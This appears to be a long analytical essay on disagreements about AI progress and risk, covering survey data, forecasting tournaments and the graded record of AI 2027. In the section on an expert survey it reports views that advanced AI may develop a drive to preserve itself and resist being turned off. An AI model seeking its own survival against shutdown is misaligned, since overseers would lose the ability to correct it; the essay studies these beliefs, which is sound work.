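None of the three papers examined claims about the speed of AI. Shumer's essay fits the pattern, since its comparison with a pandemic is more frightening than a graph of coding scores. *Fortune* published his essay and, nine days later, Chilson and Frazier's attack on it, so an outlet can gain readers from each side of a dispute. But one essay's success can't show that alarm caused it, because millions of alarming posts attract few readers. Kapoor and Narayanan's far calmer essay also found a large audience.

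Labels do a different kind of damage by hiding how much people disagree and when they change their minds. Morris places both Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky under "Doom". By her account, Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or even 50% on different occasions, while Yudkowsky puts it near 100%. These estimates justify very different policies. The label also persists when estimates change, so others will go on calling someone a doomer after she halves hers from 20% to 10%.

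Journalists use the word "doomer" too. In a report on Sacks's warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) referred to "the so-called AI doomer mindset". It defined this as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually do humanity more harm than good. A large part of the American public might fit that definition.

Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed the public's hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which turns the label into an accusation against an organised group. If critics' views come from a well-funded campaign, officials have less reason to answer them. Enthusiasts are labelled too. Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, introduces Ethan Mollick as one of generative AI's "biggest boosters" before disputing his enthusiasm for GPT-5.

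The attacks on Amodei show how labels and hostility go together. In August 2026, before his essay, Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). After the essay, the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) said he "must be the most annoying CEO in the country" and introduced him as "the effective altruist". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Knowing whether Amodei belongs to it doesn't help a reader judge whether AI companies should slow down.

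Missed predictions widen the division by lowering trust in later ones. In The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport writes that after GPT-5, bombastic predictions became harder to take at face value and critics such as Gary Marcus seemed more moderate. Karpf compares GPT-5 to Apple's Vision Pro headset, which was very impressive compared with a rival headset but a huge disappointment after what enthusiasts had promised for a year.

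Some loss of trust after a failed forecast is reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, whose forecasts come true 80% of the time, or a poor one, whose forecasts come true only 40% of the time. She gives his next forecast a 60% chance of coming true. If it fails, the chance that he is a good forecaster falls to 25%, and she should give the following forecast a 50% chance.

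When one person's claims about AI prove exaggerated, it is a mistake to trust everyone on that side of the debate less. Altman's promises about GPT-5 disappointed many people, while Peter Wildeford's forecast for it was close. A listener who thinks of both men as "boosters" will trust Wildeford less because of what Altman said.

### What divides AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts about catastrophic risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds of those who gave an occupation were academics. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

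Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The next table shows average agreement by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

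| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

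In the top two rows, which concern pace, safety researchers were more likely than the others to think that AGI is close enough to worry about and that today's methods could produce it. Their views on the danger were therefore linked to their views on the pace.

The averages in the column for safety researchers should be treated with caution. Each is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from just seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

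The clusters also overlap more than the word "worldviews" suggests. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

People who wanted AGI soon also tended to agree that we can always turn AI off (3.4 on average), while those who never wanted it tended to disagree (1.8). The survey doesn't show whether people want AGI soon because they believe AI is easy to control, or persuade themselves that it is easy to control because they want AGI.

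Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it, so doubt could also cause unfamiliarity. The link between familiarity and opinion was often weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

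Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's vivid story had much the same effect as the magazine article.

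Field sees this as a sign of stable worldviews, and thinks defensiveness may play a part. The evidence for that is weak. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. An expert with years of work in a field may also be behaving sensibly if she barely changes her mind after a few minutes' reading.

### Has anyone measured the polarisation?

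Field writes that online debate about AI risk "has begun to turn tribal", and Morris writes that public discourse on AI "has become polarized". Both may be right, but neither measured change over time. Field questioned people once, which can reveal clusters of opinion but not whether those clusters are moving apart. Morris chose statements to illustrate four positions and didn't count how many people hold each one.

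Researchers would have to ask the same groups the same question at least twice to show that beliefs about pace are polarising. LEAP has done so, and its superforecasters moved closer to the experts and further from the public. This is a growing gap between forecasters and the public, not between rival camps of people who follow AI. Researchers could measure hostility by asking people how warmly they feel towards those who think AI is advancing faster or slower than they do, as political scientists do with supporters of rival parties. None of the surveys in these disputes asked a question like this.

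In the September AP-NORC poll, reported by the Los Angeles Times, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to give high priority to limiting environmental harm. These are differences in values, but most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

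AI does not seem to have become a matter of party loyalty in the United States. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither would. That could change, because Democrats were considerably more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast.

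Hostility has occasionally become violent. Morris mentions a man who attacked Altman's home in early 2026 and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, and suggests that warnings of catastrophe might inspire such acts. Though serious for the people he threatened, one man's crime doesn't show how two groups feel about each other.

### Alliances across the camps

People who disagree about AI's pace or its dangers sometimes agree that a slowdown would be good. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) welcomes one because firms can't keep up. It cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, and an estimate that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. Firms could therefore gain a great deal from the models they already have.

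Luisa Rodriguez makes nearly the same point in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), though she starts from alarm at how quickly AI is moving rather than from productivity. She stresses that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today. Some opposition to a slowdown may come from people who imagine losing the tools they have.

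Some people who want AI to advance quickly still favour restraint. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that slower AI development is smoother, and therefore faster in the end. On that view, a company that takes more care now will lose less time later.

Some unlikely allies also share a suspicion of the AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the people who talk most about AI's existential risks have done as much as anyone to speed the industry's growth. Burry, a Wall Street investor, likewise thinks warnings of danger help AI companies sell themselves.

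These alliances may not last. A manager who wants a slowdown so that her firm can catch up would have little reason to support it once the firm had caught up, while Lifland would want it to continue until researchers knew how to make superintelligent AI safe.

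## Whose forecasts of AI progress have held up

Old forecasts that gave a date and a number are a useful test of the competing views, because they can be checked against what happened, whatever the forecaster's motives. Forecasters in 2022 expected AI to improve much more slowly on benchmarks than it did. Some well-known forecasts made since then have predicted faster progress than occurred.

### The 2022 tournament

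From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. It wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the near future well held particular views about the distant future.

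By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
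| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 7% chance sometimes happen, so one such surprise proves little. The four outcomes weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have missed all four. The results therefore look more like one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

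The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did because they expected more of it. They also expected more progress in climate technology, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

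Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so the scores don't show whose view of AI's long-term danger is right. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

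### A benchmark that moved five years in a few weeks

Experts were still underestimating progress on some benchmarks at the end of 2025. In LEAP's fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December, experts forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

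A reader's comment under the institute's post makes this less dramatic. The set had only 15 hard problems, and no model had solved more than one when the panelists answered. A score of 14% would have meant solving about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before.

Under the question's rules, the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%, so the experts' forecast was too low. But with only 15 problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so it doesn't show that five years of progress happened in a few weeks.

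### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected fast progress

People who already expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most respondents found the survey through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

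| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
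| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The revenue forecast was the furthest off in practical terms. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which would still have been too low.

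Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much those scores mean.

### How AI 2027 has scored

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, imagines AI automating coding early in 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. This was faster than its authors thought most likely. At publication, three of them had median dates for AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

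In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions of AI 2027, a scenario they had co-written (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 meant that progress was on pace and 0.5 that it was half as fast as predicted. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The forecasters put the actual score at 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for its fictional leading company. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

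If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would become about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), moving that date to the end of 2027. The same calculation would move the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then changed the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

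The 65% depends on several choices the graders made. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category to give that subject less weight. The time horizon was at 1.04 times the predicted pace when they compared it with a typical run of their 2025 model, and 0.66 times when they used their originally published graph, which contained an error. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, rates the SWE-bench forecast more favorably than the graders did, reporting that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September, close to the predicted 85%. Developers often report several scores for one model, depending on how many attempts it gets, which may explain the difference.

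In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and used 75% for their projections. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the team had dropped some old predictions, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. Their biggest numerical miss was on public attention to AI, which had hardly changed in the survey they used. They also saw no sign that China had combined its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, as it does in the scenario.

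The grade for AI's contribution to research was particularly low, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, according to a reply on Second Thoughts that is apparently from them. That revision would reduce the grade even if AI's contribution had since grown quickly.

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic sharply changed the team's view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI assistance was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Their most aggressive model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They had expected too much AI progress in 2025 and too little speedup from AI-assisted research in 2026, if METR's uncertain estimate is right.

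Their forecasts have therefore moved in both directions:

- During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030.
- In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. The change made the news in January as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.
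- By spring 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- In November 2026, every author of the latest update thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

The last item is a forecast too new to score. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%. He agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting, and he thinks they should have made much of the adjustment months earlier.

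### Executives and long-range forecasts

Heads of AI companies have made bolder and less detailed predictions. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. No such system existed by then, on any demanding definition. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. He was too early for the software industry as a whole, but he didn't say whose code he meant, and his own company may have come much closer.

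Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of its eight main predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for "weakly general AI" later between 2025 and 2026. But the question requires a single system to pass a particular kind of Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The date can move later because one requirement is awkward to meet, or because nobody runs the tests, even while models improve quickly at useful work.

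Long-range forecasts can also be too slow. Ajeya Cotra built a model to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, she predicted spending and the price of computing power well but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Cotra later finished third of the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey, so a large error in a decade-long forecast doesn't prevent someone from predicting the next year very well.

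Kokotajlo's 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" was an early success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader in 2025 might have taken the post for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. That praise comes from Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*.

### Do test scores arrive early and effects late?

Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this view, though revenue may be an exception.

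Revenue, the most direct measure in these surveys of what customers will pay for, is a large exception to this pattern. It grew much faster than even AI enthusiasts had expected. Benchmarks don't always follow the pattern either. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were lower than the forecasts from both AI Digest and *AI 2027*. Whether a result counts as early also depends on whose forecast it is compared with. A gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad astonished the superforecasters of 2022, but it might not have surprised the people who answered the AI Digest survey.

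Public concern about AI was lower than both the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* forecast, but this result depends heavily on the poll question. Fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, yet in 2026 majorities told several pollsters that AI was moving too fast. A forecaster who predicted growing public concern could be badly wrong on the first question and roughly right on the second. Lifland and colleagues wonder whether they should have measured public attention differently.

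The pattern can also result from which questions people ask and which resolve first. People tend to write forecasting questions about benchmarks that models have just begun to solve, where scores often rise quickly. Questions about productivity or employment take longer to resolve, and other causes can outweigh AI's effect, so the early results come disproportionately from benchmarks. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025, and those about the size of the software industry and the number of people employed won't resolve until 2030.

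ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, shows how a test's design can make AI reach a milestone sooner. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of those who chose an early date also thought beating the score wouldn't mean much. The human score comes from one exercise in 2024, and many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps more than judgement.

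The organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks. If the chance that one of them would beat the human score by luck were 5% each time, the chance of at least one lucky win in a year would be 74%. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down an AI victory, but the objection is sound.

A fairer test of Patel's claim would have the same people forecast each benchmark and a practical outcome that depends on the same skill. For programming, they could forecast SWE-bench scores and the number of finished software releases. If scores repeatedly exceeded the forecasts while releases fell short of them, selection would be a much weaker explanation.

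### Bets

People who bet on a forecast have to agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong. In 2022, Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, but Musk didn't accept. In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser will donate to a charity that the winner chooses.

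The two men agreed on a test without having to change their views, but the test measures breadth more than speed. Brundage would lose even if AI could do seven of the tasks and had transformed several professions.

Bets work badly for people who expect AGI to make money worthless or kill everyone, because they couldn't use their winnings if they were right. One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose he pays $10,000 now and gets $20,000 back in five years if AGI hasn't arrived. The believer has the money while it is still useful, but she is in effect borrowing at about 15% a year, and a bank might charge her less. In a comment on a forum copy of Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* (2025), a reader who offers to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines says that bank loans may be the better deal, and suggests taking those first and then his bet. A believer who declines such an offer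 may have found cheaper credit, so her refusal is poor evidence that she doubts her forecast.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 22 people. The "concerned" group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "sceptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

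Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point. They were much closer on a broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics evidently thought AI could do serious harm, but mainly rejected the idea of a catastrophe this century.

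### What the AI 2027 and normal-technology authors agreed

Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI's effects to take decades, published a joint statement called *Common Ground* in November 2025 with three people who helped write *AI 2027*. It followed a workshop that July, where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted the statement.

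Both sides thought AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, but might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. Neither a record benchmark score nor a failed booking would therefore be evidence for one side over the other. Both expected "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, to arrive no earlier than 2029. They also agreed that a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

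The two groups still disagreed about how much benchmarks reveal. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think a model could solve every problem in a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace programmers, and they expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. A separate reply from the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can be developed.

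The agreement on dates has since weakened. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave estimates of 35–65% for the chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Those at the upper end can no longer expect strong AGI to arrive in 2029 or later.

Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction may already have failed if OpenAI's reported proof on the Navier–Stokes equations is correct, depending on whether mathematics counts as science and how much people guided the model.

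### What each side has said would count against it

| Observation | Who named it | What it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build and deploy strong AGI by about 2035 | Kapoor and Narayanan | The normal-technology view |
| A company develops a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory | Narayanan | His speed limit on AI development |
| AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus and Brundage | Marcus's scepticism if it happens, Brundage's optimism if it doesn't |
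| The 80% time horizon falls well short of three working weeks at the end of 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | The pace in *AI 2027* |

Only the observation about strong AGI appears in a document that both the *AI 2027* and normal-technology authors signed. It would settle much of their disagreement, but far too late to help anyone prepare. When a reader of the joint statement asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, the signers said they were working on shared measures that could distinguish their two futures earlier.

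The time-horizon test will be the first to come up, but its result may be unclear because three working weeks is about 120 hours, and METR's current tasks can reliably measure only up to 16. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the rapid takeoff in their scenario would begin in 2027.
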